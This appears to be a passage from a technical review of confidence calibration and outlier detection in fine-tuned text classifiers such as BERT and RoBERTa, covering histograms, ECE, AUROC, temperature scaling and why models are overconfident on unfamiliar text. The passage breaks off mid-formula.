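The claim that no label is true is harder to defend when one of the labels is a catch-all such as "not a paraphrase". In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) formed every possible pair from a set of Quora questions, about 8.5 billion pairs. They treated a pair as a paraphrase only if the existing labels linked its two questions, directly or through other questions, and about one pair in 190,000 qualified. For two questions drawn at random, "not a paraphrase" is therefore right more than 99.999% of the time, and a model that reported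 50% confidence in that label would be badly underconfident.

High confidence on unrelated text is defensible only if the model predicts "not a paraphrase", which it doesn't always do. The non-paraphrases in Quora's data are mostly questions on similar topics, so the training data contain few unrelated pairs. Mussmann and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on these data confidently labeled "How do I overcome seasonal affective disorder?" and "How do I solve puberty problem?" as paraphrases. When they set RoBERTa's threshold so high that only a fifth of the true paraphrases passed, 2.5% of the pairs that passed were paraphrases.

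Such errors are still rare. The figures imply roughly 340,000 false alarms among 8.5 billion pairs, or about 4 in 100,000. More pairs may have scored above 50% but below that high threshold. Even so, it is quite possible that a Quora model usually labels unrelated text "not a paraphrase" and that its confidence is justified.

He and colleagues report that average confidence on WikiText passages rose to nearly 100%, but not which label the model chose. They also do not explain how a passage entered a classifier built for two sentences. The instructions for their code, thu-ml's *Calibration of Fine-tuned Masked Language Models*, name scripts for preprocessing and calibration without describing the format. The format matters:

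- A passage entered alone forms no pair, so neither label clearly applies.
- Two different passages, or two halves of one passage, are almost certainly not paraphrases.
- A passage entered twice would be a trivial paraphrase.

Without the labels and the format, we can conclude from the result that the model does not give low confidence on Wikipedia text, which is a real defect for anyone who relies on low confidence as a warning. We cannot conclude that the model's answers were wrong.

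Kong and colleagues tested a topic classifier on articles from newsgroups it hadn't been trained on, so all 15 of its labels were false and high confidence in any of them was an error. An article may still fit some labels better than others, since one about a sport may resemble another sport's newsgroup more than a computing one. That resemblance makes the label less wrong than the rest, but it doesn't justify 95% confidence that the label is right.

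### Good calibration can mean poor detection

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* shows that when the labels still apply, a model's confidence can be rightly high on unfamiliar text and therefore a poor way to detect it. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and tested it on Yelp's reviews of businesses. It was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of new film reviews, so a calibrated model should be about equally confident on both. Confidence separated the two sources with an AUROC of only 57.5%, close to guessing, while perplexity reached 98.7%.

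The other changes of domain follow the same pattern. The table gives five of the twelve, including two with RTE, a natural language inference dataset that has two labels instead of three.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RTE | −22.6 | 78.7% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | −9.3 | 85.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | −5.0 | 61.8% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | +0.6 | 57.5% |
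| RTE | SNLI | +6.9 | 45.1% |

The AUROC was between 75.6% and 85.9% in the five cases where accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45.1% and 67.1% in the other seven. Confidence was mostly useful for detecting the new domain when the model had become worse at its task, which is how calibrated confidence should behave. Detecting a change of source whether or not accuracy falls requires a different score.

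Li and colleagues count such cases as failures of detection. They trained BART, another pre-trained language model, on MNLI. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI inputs also accepted more than 95% of SNLI inputs, so it detected SNLI inputs no better than chance. But SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so accepting its inputs is a mistake only if the model gets them wrong. Forcing low confidence on unfamiliar inputs can also do harm. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with outlier exposure, its accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures fell by more than 10%.

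When every label is false, calibration and detection no longer conflict, because both require low confidence. Arora and colleagues trained a model on four of 14 categories of Wikipedia text. Using the model's confidence to detect text from the other ten gave an AUROC of 88.8%, compared with 75.4% for perplexity.

A model can detect outliers well and still be poorly calibrated on them. If it gives every familiar input 99.9% confidence and every outlier 99%, its AUROC is a perfect 100%, but a user who accepts any answer with at least 90% confidence will accept every outlier. Kong and colleagues reject AUROC as a measure of calibration for this reason. They instead average the F1 score, which combines missed outliers and false alarms, over confidence thresholds up to 50%, so an outlier counts as detected only if the model gives it low confidence. This measure suits their topic classifiers, which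 have at least eight labels. A paraphrase model would always score zero because it has only two labels, so its confidence cannot fall below 50%.

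## Confidence histograms and the overconfidence they show

A confidence histogram shows how many test inputs fall into each range of confidence. Drawing one doesn't require correct answers, so it works for outliers, which have none, as well as for text that has them. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used histograms for this reason.

### Building and reading a histogram

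1. Fine-tune the model, then leave it unchanged. Collect a test set of in-domain inputs, one of out-of-domain inputs and one of outliers.
2. Run the model on every input and record its confidence and the label it predicts.
3. Divide the range from 1/K to 100% into equal bins. A two-label model needs bins only from 50% upwards.
4. Count the inputs in each bin and divide by the size of the set.
5. Draw the histograms on the same scale and add each set's mean confidence. Where someone has marked the answers, add the accuracy too.

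The division in step 4 matters because the test sets differ in size. He et al. used 20,216 Quora validation pairs, 5,060 pairs of tweets and 3,760 pieces of Wikipedia text. With raw counts, the Quora bars would be the tallest in almost every bin.

The comparison in step 5 comes from Guo and colleagues, who used it on two networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. Mean confidence nearly matched accuracy for the 5-layer network but was far above it for the 110-layer network, although the larger network was right more often.

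Suppose a paraphrase model gives the following results on 1,000 inputs of each kind. The numbers are invented.

| Confidence | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| 70–80% | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 80–90% | 140 | 120 | 30 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 750 | 950 |
| **Mean confidence** | 89.1% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| **Accuracy** | 88% | 80% | None |
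| **Gap** | 1.1 points | 10.2 points | None |

The means treat every input as if it were at the midpoint of its bin. For the in-domain set,

(40 × 55% + 50 × 65% + 70 × 75% + 140 × 85% + 700 × 95%) / 1,000 = 89.1%.

This can be wrong by up to five points, so testers should average the recorded confidences when they have them.

The model's confidence nearly matches its accuracy on in-domain inputs. On out-of-domain inputs, it is right less often but slightly more confident, which produces the gap of 10.2 points. Its mean confidence on the outliers is 44 points too high when measured against an even split between the two labels. A program that acts on any answer with at least 90% confidence would act on 70% of the in-domain inputs, 75% of the out-of-domain inputs and 95% of the outliers.

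### What the gap leaves out

The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is a lower bound on the ECE:

|mean confidence − accuracy| = |Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × (conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))| ≤ Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)| = ECE.

The left side adds up the bins' gaps between confidence and accuracy before taking the absolute value, so overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another. The right side takes the absolute value of each gap first. The two sides are equal only if no bin is overconfident while another is underconfident.

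The in-domain column could hide such a cancellation. Its 880 right answers might be spread as follows.

| Confidence | Right answers expected | Right answers found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 22 | 26 | 4 |
| 60–70% | 32.5 | 36 | 3.5 |
| 70–80% | 52.5 | 56 | 3.5 |
| 80–90% | 119 | 119 | 0 |
| 90–100% | 665 | 643 | −22 |

The model has 11 more right answers than expected in the lowest three bins and 22 fewer in the top one. The gap is the net shortfall of 11 in 1,000, or 1.1 points, while the ECE is 33 in 1,000, or 3.3 points. A small gap is therefore not proof of good calibration, but a gap of 10.2 points means the ECE is at least 10.2 points.

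Ovadia and colleagues included outliers in a measure based on accuracy by counting any answer to an outlier as wrong. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar text, discarded every prediction below a confidence threshold, and calculated the accuracy of the rest.

If the 1,000 in-domain inputs and 1,000 outliers from the example are combined, accepting every answer gives an accuracy of 44% (880 of 2,000). Accepting only answers with at least 90% confidence gives 39% (643 of 1,650). The threshold lowers accuracy, when it should raise it, because it removes more in-domain inputs than outliers.

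### A sentiment classifier on news text

Real classifiers vary in how badly they do on this kind of test. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained several models to classify film reviews from SST-2 as positive or negative. They gave the models text from five other datasets, including news sentences from a translation dataset and articles from 20 Newsgroups. RoBERTa's confidence histograms for the film reviews and the news sentences overlapped.

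They measured the overlap with AUROC and with a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate is the share of film reviews that fall below a confidence threshold set just high enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text. A random score would have a false alarm rate of 95%.

| Model | News: AUROC | News: false alarms | Newsgroups: AUROC | Newsgroups: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 58% | 100% | 17% | 100% |
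| LSTM | 58% | 90% | 44% | 94% |
| BERT-Base | 85% | 48% | 83% | 35% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 83% | 65% | 90% | 22% |

The bag-of-words model ignores word order, and the LSTM, an older type of network, reads words in sequence. Neither was pre-trained as BERT and RoBERTa were, although the LSTM used word representations learned from other text. The bag-of-words model's AUROC of 17% means that it was usually more confident about a newsgroup article than about a film review.

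RoBERTa did much better, but catching 95% of the news sentences would still require rejecting 65% of the film reviews. A small group of very confident outliers is enough to push the threshold up and raise the false alarm rate. This is why RoBERTa's average false alarm rate over the five datasets was ten points worse than BERT-Base's (43% against 33%), even though its average AUROC was slightly better (88.7% against 88.1%).

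Some of the confidence on news text may be justified, since a news sentence can express an opinion. The figures also measure only how familiar and unfamiliar text rank against each other, not how high the confidence was.

### Unseen newsgroups

The histograms of Kong and colleagues allow a firmer conclusion because they cover the five newsgroups left out of training, where every answer was wrong. They compare BERT's confidence on 1,699 articles with that of a convolutional network (CNN), a smaller network that detects short patterns of words. BERT was often highly confident in its wrong answers.

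BERT was also worse calibrated than the CNN on new articles from the 15 familiar newsgroups. Its accuracy was higher (87.4% against 83.9%), but so was its ECE (9.5 points against 4.0). Kong and colleagues concluded from this that fine-tuned language models can be even more miscalibrated than earlier networks.

### Four models in and out of domain

Desai and Durrett reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They compared BERT and RoBERTa (about 110 million parameters each) with two models that had no comparable pre-training: the Decomposable Attention model (DA, 382,000 parameters) and ESIM (4 million). They trained every model on each task's in-domain dataset and averaged the ECE over five runs.

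| Test set | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 9.8 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 6.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| HellaSwag (out-of-domain) | 40.4 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 11.9 |

Every model had a higher ECE out of domain than in domain on every task. BERT and RoBERTa had clearly lower ECE than the older models on MNLI and HellaSwag, but on the tweets ESIM was as well calibrated as BERT and slightly better calibrated than RoBERTa. On SNLI, both older models were better calibrated than both newer ones. The headline claim that pre-trained models are better calibrated is therefore true for most of these comparisons, with exceptions both in and out of domain.

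The HellaSwag figures need particular caution. Desai and Durrett split the original development set in half to make their validation and test sets. RoBERTa answered 59.0% of one half correctly and 41.7% of the other, and BERT's ECE was 2.2 points on one and 12.6 on the other. Accuracy should not differ by nearly that much between random halves of about 5,000 questions each. The published ECE may depend heavily on which questions ended up in the test half.

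### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams used different tasks, baselines and training procedures, any of which could have affected the result.

| | Kong and colleagues, newsgroups | Desai and Durrett |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 15 | 2 to 4 |
| Training examples | 7,010 | 73,547 to 549,368 |
| Passes over the data | Up to 10 | Up to 3, with early stopping |
| BERT's learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |
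| BERT's in-domain ECE | 9.5 | 2.5 to 2.7 |

The most likely explanation is the amount of data and the number of training passes. A model that sees the same few thousand articles up to ten times can keep becoming more confident about examples it already gets right. Accuracy is a less likely explanation, because BERT was well calibrated on SWAG even though it answered only 79.4% of the questions correctly. However, neither team varied the data or the passes to test this.

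How much worse BERT's calibration looks also depends on the baseline. Guo and colleagues had earlier trained a simple word-averaging network on all 20 newsgroups and measured an ECE of 8.0 points. Kong and colleagues measured 11.6 points for BERT on the same 20 categories. BERT is still worse, but by less than it was against the CNN, so the CNN may have been unusually well calibrated.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) criticises earlier studies for comparing only one or two types of pre-trained model. Its larger comparison found that calibration was fairly consistent across tasks and domains, except for XLNet, which was the most vulnerable to a change of domain. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that image classifiers fine-tuned from large pre-trained models were substantially better calibrated on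 shifted data than those trained from scratch.

Pre-training probably helps, but a small labelled dataset and many passes over it can outweigh the benefit. A model can be better calibrated than its predecessors and still be badly overconfident on tweets.

### Confidence during fine-tuning

These figures all describe models after training, but He and colleagues also tracked confidence during training. They fine-tuned the base-sized RoBERTa on the Quora pairs for three epochs, or complete passes over the data, which took about 34,000 updates of 32 pairs each. At various points they measured the model's mean confidence on the Quora pairs, the tweets and the Wikipedia text, and its ECE on the two sets with labels.

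Mean confidence rose on all three sets. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger on the tweets than on the Quora pairs, so the ECE was larger too. Confidence was highest on the Wikipedia text throughout training and approached 100% after three epochs.

He et al. report an accuracy of 91.3% and an ECE of 2.4 points on the Quora test pairs, and 86.2% and 10.1 points on the tweets, averaged over five runs. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE, so mean confidence was at most about 94% on Quora and 96% on the tweets.

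A mean near 100% also limits the histogram's shape. If the mean is 99%, no more than a tenth of the inputs can have confidence of 90% or less, because a larger share would pull the mean below 99%. At least nine in ten pieces of Wikipedia text would then pass a 90% threshold.

He et al. conclude that early stopping cannot fix the problem, because the model was more confident on the outliers than on the other sets from the start of training. Stopping sooner would give a model that is less confident overall but still more confident on Wikipedia text than on Quora questions.

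The study covers one model and one task, which He and colleagues chose as a typical failure case with a large difference in ECE between domains. The difference was much smaller in natural language inference, where their fully fine-tuned model had an ECE of 2.2 points on SNLI and 4.1 on MNLI. They report no training curves for outliers on that task.

Other text classifiers rank outliers differently. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, RoBERTa was usually less confident on unfamiliar text than on film reviews, with an AUROC between 83% and 92% on all five datasets. Ovadia and colleagues trained an LSTM on ten of 20 newsgroups and tested it on the other ten and on unrelated sentences from a language-modelling dataset. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels have equal probability. With most of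 the methods they tried, entropy was highest on the unrelated sentences, lower on the unseen newsgroups and lowest on the familiar ones.

Therefore, not all text classifiers, or even all fine-tuned RoBERTa models, are extremely confident on outliers. The Quora model may be unusual because it has a catch-all label, "not a paraphrase", that topic and sentiment classifiers lack.

Newer models can still become overconfident after fine-tuning. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, made them so overconfident that their confidence scores were of little use. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples generally left them better calibrated.

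### Why one temperature cannot repair it

Temperature scaling fails here, even though the model is too confident everywhere, because the inputs that need the largest correction differ from those used to choose the temperature.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give a form of the method that needs only the original probabilities:

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

Suppose a two-label model reports 95% confidence on in-domain inputs and is right on 90% of them, but reports 99% on an outlier.

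| | Original | T = 1.34 | T = 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain input | 95% | 90% | 53% |
| Outlier | 99% | 97% | 55% |

A temperature of 1.34 corrects the in-domain confidence exactly but lowers the outlier confidence only to 97%. Lowering the outlier confidence to 55% takes a temperature of about 23, which reduces the in-domain confidence to 53%. The model is still right on 90% of in-domain inputs, so it is now 37 points underconfident on them, and a 90% confidence threshold would reject all of its answers.

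No value in between solves the problem. With two labels whose logits differ by g, the confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)),

which rises with g at every positive temperature. If the outlier starts with the larger g, it stays more confident than the in-domain input whatever T is.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has probabilities of 62%, 19% and 19%, and another has 60%, 40% and almost 0%. A temperature of 2 lowers their confidence to about 47% and 55%. The size of the drop depends on how each input's probability is spread over the other labels, so outliers' confidence will not necessarily fall further than that of other inputs.

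Mattei and Loureiro proved that raising the temperature increases a classifier's uncertainty on any input. They also describe methods that use a neural network to choose a separate temperature for each input. Such a network could lower confidence only on outliers, but it would have to work as an outlier detector to do so.

The temperatures that Desai and Durrett fitted show how much the best value varies even among inputs with right answers.

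| Model | SNLI | MNLI | QQP | TwitterPPDB | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 2.91 | 0.99 | 3.61 |
| RoBERTa | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 2.79 | 1.10 | 2.77 |

Every out-of-domain temperature is above 1, so the models were overconfident on all three out-of-domain sets. The ECE alone could not have shown this because it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. RoBERTa's Twitter temperature of 2.79 would lower its confidence on a Quora pair from 95% to 74%, which is too low for a model that is right on 91% of Quora pairs.

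Desai and Durrett also tested fitting the temperature in-domain and applying it elsewhere, as users usually must. RoBERTa's ECE fell from 3.6 to 1.5 points on MNLI, where the best temperature is close to the best in-domain one. It fell less on the tweets, from 9.6 to 7.9, and on HellaSwag, from 11.9 to 11.2. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that temperature scaling worked for mildly distorted photographs, but the ECE rose sharply with stronger distortions. When they scrambled the inputs of a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made its probabilities less accurate.

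Outliers have no correct labels to use in fitting a temperature. If testers aimed for an even split of probability across the K classes instead, the best temperature for outliers alone would be infinite, because every increase in T brings the confidence closer to 1/K. As a compromise, testers can mix some unfamiliar inputs into the fitting data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* tried this with images from outside the training classes. Among fine-tuned classifiers, this method gave the best average calibration over familiar and shifted images on six of eight datasets. The shifted images had correct labels, so this result does not cover outliers.

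*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that overconfidence was the main failure of Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on out-of-distribution data. A method that trains the model for calibration corrected this overconfidence more robustly than temperature scaling did.

### Label smoothing has a similar limit

Label smoothing also lowers confidence whether or not an input is familiar. Desai and Durrett trained models with smoothed targets that gave the correct label 90% of the probability. The table shows RoBERTa's ECE after training with and without label smoothing.

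| Test set | Ordinary training | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| QQP (in-domain) | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| SWAG (in-domain) | 1.8 | 8.8 |
| MNLI (out-of-domain) | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| TwitterPPDB (out-of-domain) | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| HellaSwag (out-of-domain) | 11.9 | 2.1 |

For BERT and RoBERTa together, smoothing raised the ECE in all six in-domain tests and lowered it in five of the six out-of-domain tests. It helped most on HellaSwag, where the original model was far too confident, and made calibration worse where confidence was already about right. Someone who knows that a model will mostly be used on difficult, unfamiliar text might accept worse in-domain calibration in exchange. A training target of 90% does little to prevent overconfidence on outliers, since a model that gave every input 90% confidence would meet the target exactly.

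### Good ranking with high confidence

AUROC depends only on how the inputs rank by confidence, not on how high their confidence is. With two labels, temperature scaling never changes this ranking, so AUROC is the same at every temperature. At T = 23, almost every confidence would be near 50%, but the AUROC for the in-domain inputs and outliers would be the same as at T = 1.34.

The measure that Kong and colleagues prefer to AUROC flags every input with confidence below a threshold τ. Its F1 score, F₁(τ), is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar and the share of unfamiliar inputs that are flagged. The average over 50 thresholds is

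NBAUCC = (1/50) × Σᵢ F₁(i/100), for i from 1 to 50.

NBAUCC stands for "normalized bounded area under the calibration curve". Kong and colleagues illustrate it with two models that both give 90% and 95% confidence to two familiar inputs. The first model gives two unfamiliar inputs 80% and 85%, and the second gives them 10% and 15%. Both models have an AUROC of 100%, but the first has an NBAUCC of 0% and the second about 77%. The first model can separate the inputs only with a threshold between 85% and 90%, which a user would be unlikely to find without examples of the unfamiliar text.

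On this measure, fine-tuned BERT did poorly, especially on unseen classes.

| Training data | Unfamiliar text | BERT | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing | Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 newsgroups | 5 unseen newsgroups | 2.7% | 6.6% | 5.7% | 9.7% |
| 20 newsgroups | Film reviews | 21.7% | 32.6% | 41.1% | 63.9% |
| 100 scientific fields | 34 unseen fields | 23.1% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 35.6% |
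| 134 scientific fields | News articles | 49.8% | 53.3% | 58.5% | 71.1% |

An NBAUCC of 2.7% means that thresholds up to 50% were almost useless for finding the unseen newsgroups. The method in the last column penalises confidence on artificially distorted inputs during training. It helped most with film reviews and did little for the unseen newsgroups.

Temperature scaling raised the NBAUCC in all six of Kong and colleagues' tests, including the four in the table, although they write that it cannot improve calibration on out-of-distribution data. Lowering confidence moves some unfamiliar inputs below the thresholds, even though a single temperature cannot give every group of inputs the right level of confidence.

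Ranking inputs by confidence also works badly in the invented example at the start. If ties within a bin count as half, the AUROC between in-domain inputs and outliers is about 37%, so a detector based on confidence would do worse than guessing.

In current models, too, better ranking does not always come with better calibration. *CALIBER* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report its confidence on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of questions. Competing methods sometimes separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, as measured by AUROC, but had higher calibration error.

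### What histograms hide

A histogram does not show which answers are right, so two models can have identical histograms on the tweets while one is right on 95% of them and the other on 70%. Even a low calibration error does not show how a model reaches its answers. *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) examined fine-tuned models that rely on shortcuts, such as keywords that happen to go with a label in the training data. It found that good calibration was not a reliable sign that a model's decision rules would work on other text.

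Wide bins hide differences at the top of the scale, where most predictions fall. A bin from 90% to 100% groups confidences of 91% and 99.99% together. In a two-label model, the first corresponds to a gap of 2.3 between the logits and the second to a gap of 9.2, so a change of temperature would affect them very differently. Testers can avoid this problem by using narrower bins near 100% or by plotting the gap between the logits directly.

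Reporting only the mean discards even more information. A mean confidence of 75% could come from a model with 75% confidence on every outlier, or from one with 50% confidence on half of them and 100% on the other half. With a 90% threshold for action, the first model would trigger no actions and the second would trigger one on half of the outliers.

The usual histogram also combines all predicted labels, so it doesn't show how often the Quora model classifies Wikipedia text as "not a paraphrase". A separate histogram for each predicted label would show this with almost no extra work, because the model outputs the label along with the confidence.

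## Why fine-tuned models are overconfident on unfamiliar text

Fine-tuned classifiers often have confidence far above 1/K on text that fits none of their K labels. The Quora model in He and colleagues' study was more confident on Wikipedia text than on new Quora questions. Researchers have offered several explanations: networks grow more certain as inputs move away from the training data, classifiers ignore features unrelated to the label, training makes models represent unfamiliar inputs much like familiar ones, and the loss keeps rewarding more extreme logits. Most tests of these explanations used images or simulated data, so we must partly infer how well each applies to text.

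### Extrapolation towards certainty

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier grows almost certain as its input moves far enough away from the data. The theorem covers networks built from weighted sums and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are

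f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row of weights per label and a has one constant per label. If no two rows of V are identical, then for almost any input x and any small ε there is a scale α and a label k with

exp(f_k(αx)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(αx)) ≥ 1 − ε.

The proof is short:

1. As α grows, the point αx moves along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. There are finitely many of them, so from some α onwards the line stays in a single region.
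2. In that region, the logit of label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is row k of V. For almost every x, one label has the largest v_k · x.
3. That label's lead over each of the others grows in proportion to α, so its probability approaches 100%.

Suppose a two-label model's logit for one label exceeds the other by 0.3α + 0.2. Its confidence is 62% at α = 1, 96% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 30. Temperature scaling can lower these figures, but for any fixed T, confidence still approaches 100% as α grows.

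The distance needed to produce high confidence can be small. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor, α, until each of four ordinary image classifiers reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8.1 and 28.1 for the other three.

The theorem doesn't apply to BERT-class models because it requires an unbounded input space. A text classifier accepts sequences of limited length from a fixed vocabulary, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. Layer normalisation also rescales the 768 numbers for each token to a standard spread several times within the network, which is why Rashid and colleagues could treat the logits of such networks as bounded.

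The classification layer adds a bound of its own. In the standard versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the features pass through the tanh function, whose output lies between −1 and 1, just before the final weights. With two labels, the gap between the logits is

g = Σᵢ (w₁ᵢ − w₀ᵢ) tᵢ + (b₁ − b₀), with every tᵢ between −1 and 1,

so it can never exceed Σᵢ |w₁ᵢ − w₀ᵢ| + |b₁ − b₀|.

The limit on the gap g can still be large. The usual software initializes these weights randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 768 features, the limit is then about 17 before any training, which corresponds to a confidence above 99.99999%.

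*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks that predict a number instead of a label. Without layer normalisation, some training sets produce outputs that grow without limit. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average output over random starting weights stays bounded for every input. This guarantee depends on how training selects the weights, because no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data equally well.

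Ziomek and colleagues also fitted small networks to a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the ordinary networks' predictions continued the trend at the edge, while the normalised networks' predictions soon levelled off. A classifier that levelled off similarly would keep roughly the confidence it had at the edge of its training data, which may already be 99%. This is an inference, because they did not test classifiers.

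Overconfidence on inputs very far from the training data also seems to be a different problem from overconfidence on ordinary unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues trained an image classifier with ten classes to give low confidence on random noise. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, an even split across the classes. On photographs from a related dataset with 100 other classes, it only fell from 76.4% to 76.1%. Wikipedia prose given to a paraphrase model is much more like those photographs than like noise.

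### Features that have no bearing on the label

Arora and colleagues split the features of a text into semantic and background features. The background features cancel out of p(y | x), so an ideal classifier should not become less confident when only the style or topic of a text changes. Their simulation can be used to calculate how confidence changes.

They generated data with two equally common classes and 200 features. Each semantic feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, each background feature averages 0 in both, and every feature has independent random noise with a variance of 1. The logit gap of the best possible classifier is half the difference between the input's squared distances from the two class centres:

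log [p(1 | x) / p(0 | x)] = ½‖x − μ⁰‖² − ½‖x − μ¹‖² = 2 Σᵢ sᵢ.

Here μ¹ and μ⁰ are the class centres, and the sum runs over the semantic features only. Background features add the same amount to both distances, so they cancel out. Adding 1,000 to every background feature would not change the confidence.

In the simulation, confidence did not distinguish new inputs from old ones under a background shift of any size, but it did under semantic shift. Arora and colleagues made 40 of the 200 features semantic, then reduced the overlap between the old and new sets of semantic features in steps of 10%. The AUROC of confidence rose from chance when the sets overlapped fully to nearly perfect when they did not overlap.

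The settings imply that the model is often overconfident despite that high AUROC. On a familiar input, 40 features contribute about 2 each to the logit gap, so its size is about 80. If none of the 40 features carries any information about the class, the gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2√40, or 12.6. A gap of 4.6 in size is enough for 99% confidence, so about 72% of these inputs would get at least that much confidence, although they contain no evidence for either label.

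This classifier is optimal for its training data. It adds up 40 clues that were all reliable in training, and on meaningless input a chance imbalance among them produces the same kind of total as real evidence. Text classifiers also combine many clues, so this may be a large part of why they are confident on outliers. But real clues are not independent, and the simulated classifier is still much more confident on familiar inputs (gaps near 80) than on unfamiliar ones. The simulation also does not explain why Wikipedia text would score higher than Quora questions.

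Real classifiers are somewhat sensitive to background features. Arora and colleagues added 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to short film reviews, using Wikipedia for one group and online comments for the other. RoBERTa's confidence was less sensitive to this difference than perplexity was. But when they replaced the base-sized RoBERTa with one about three times as large, confidence became much better at separating IMDB from Yelp reviews. They suspect that the larger model represents some background features.

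A pure change of background would also leave accuracy intact, so it can't make a model overconfident on tweets. That requires a feature to lose its connection with the label, and word overlap is one candidate. Models trained on MNLI tend to treat a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words as entailed. The HANS dataset tests for this with high-overlap pairs, many of which are not entailed. An MNLI-trained RoBERTa was almost as confident on HANS as on MNLI (an AUROC of 55.0%), while perplexity separated the two almost perfectly (98.3%). A paraphrase model could make the same mistake with two tweets that repeat a headline but disagree on a detail.

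### Foreign inputs inside a class region

A classifier's last layer computes confidence only from where the features h(x) lie relative to the boundary between the labels. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, identify this as a basic defect. Suppose a model has two features, its logit gap equals the first feature, and its training examples cluster around (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The model gives 95% confidence both at (3, 0), in the middle of a cluster, and at (3, 100), far from every training example.

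Liu and colleagues call a model distance aware if some measure u of its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data:

u(x) = v(d(x, training data)),

where v is an increasing function and d is the average squared distance from x to the training inputs. For text, the distance should reflect meaning instead of spelling. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a simple reason to treat distance as a sign of ignorance: a distant input stops being distant once someone adds it to the training set.

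Some classifiers become less confident far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example contributes less to the logits the farther it is from the input. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all the examples, the logits become nearly equal and each of the K labels gets a probability of about 1/K. High confidence far from the data therefore comes from the architecture.

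Liu and colleagues' method, SNGP, gives an ordinary network a last layer of this kind. The layer is an approximate Gaussian process, which makes predictions according to how similar an input's features are to those of the training examples. The similarity of two inputs is

exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖² / 2),

which is 0.61 when their features are a distance of 1 apart and 0.01 at a distance of 3. When nothing similar is available, the layer reports high variance, and the confidence falls.

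An output layer that detects unfamiliar text by its distance from the training data works only if the features preserve that distance. Representing the difference between a film review and a software manual doesn't reduce a sentiment classifier's training loss, so its features may not retain it. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this failure, known as feature collapse, with two clusters of points on a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a single line, which placed a point that had been far from both clusters on top of one of them. No later layer could have recognised that point as unusual.

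The proposed remedy is to require that, for any two inputs,

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖,

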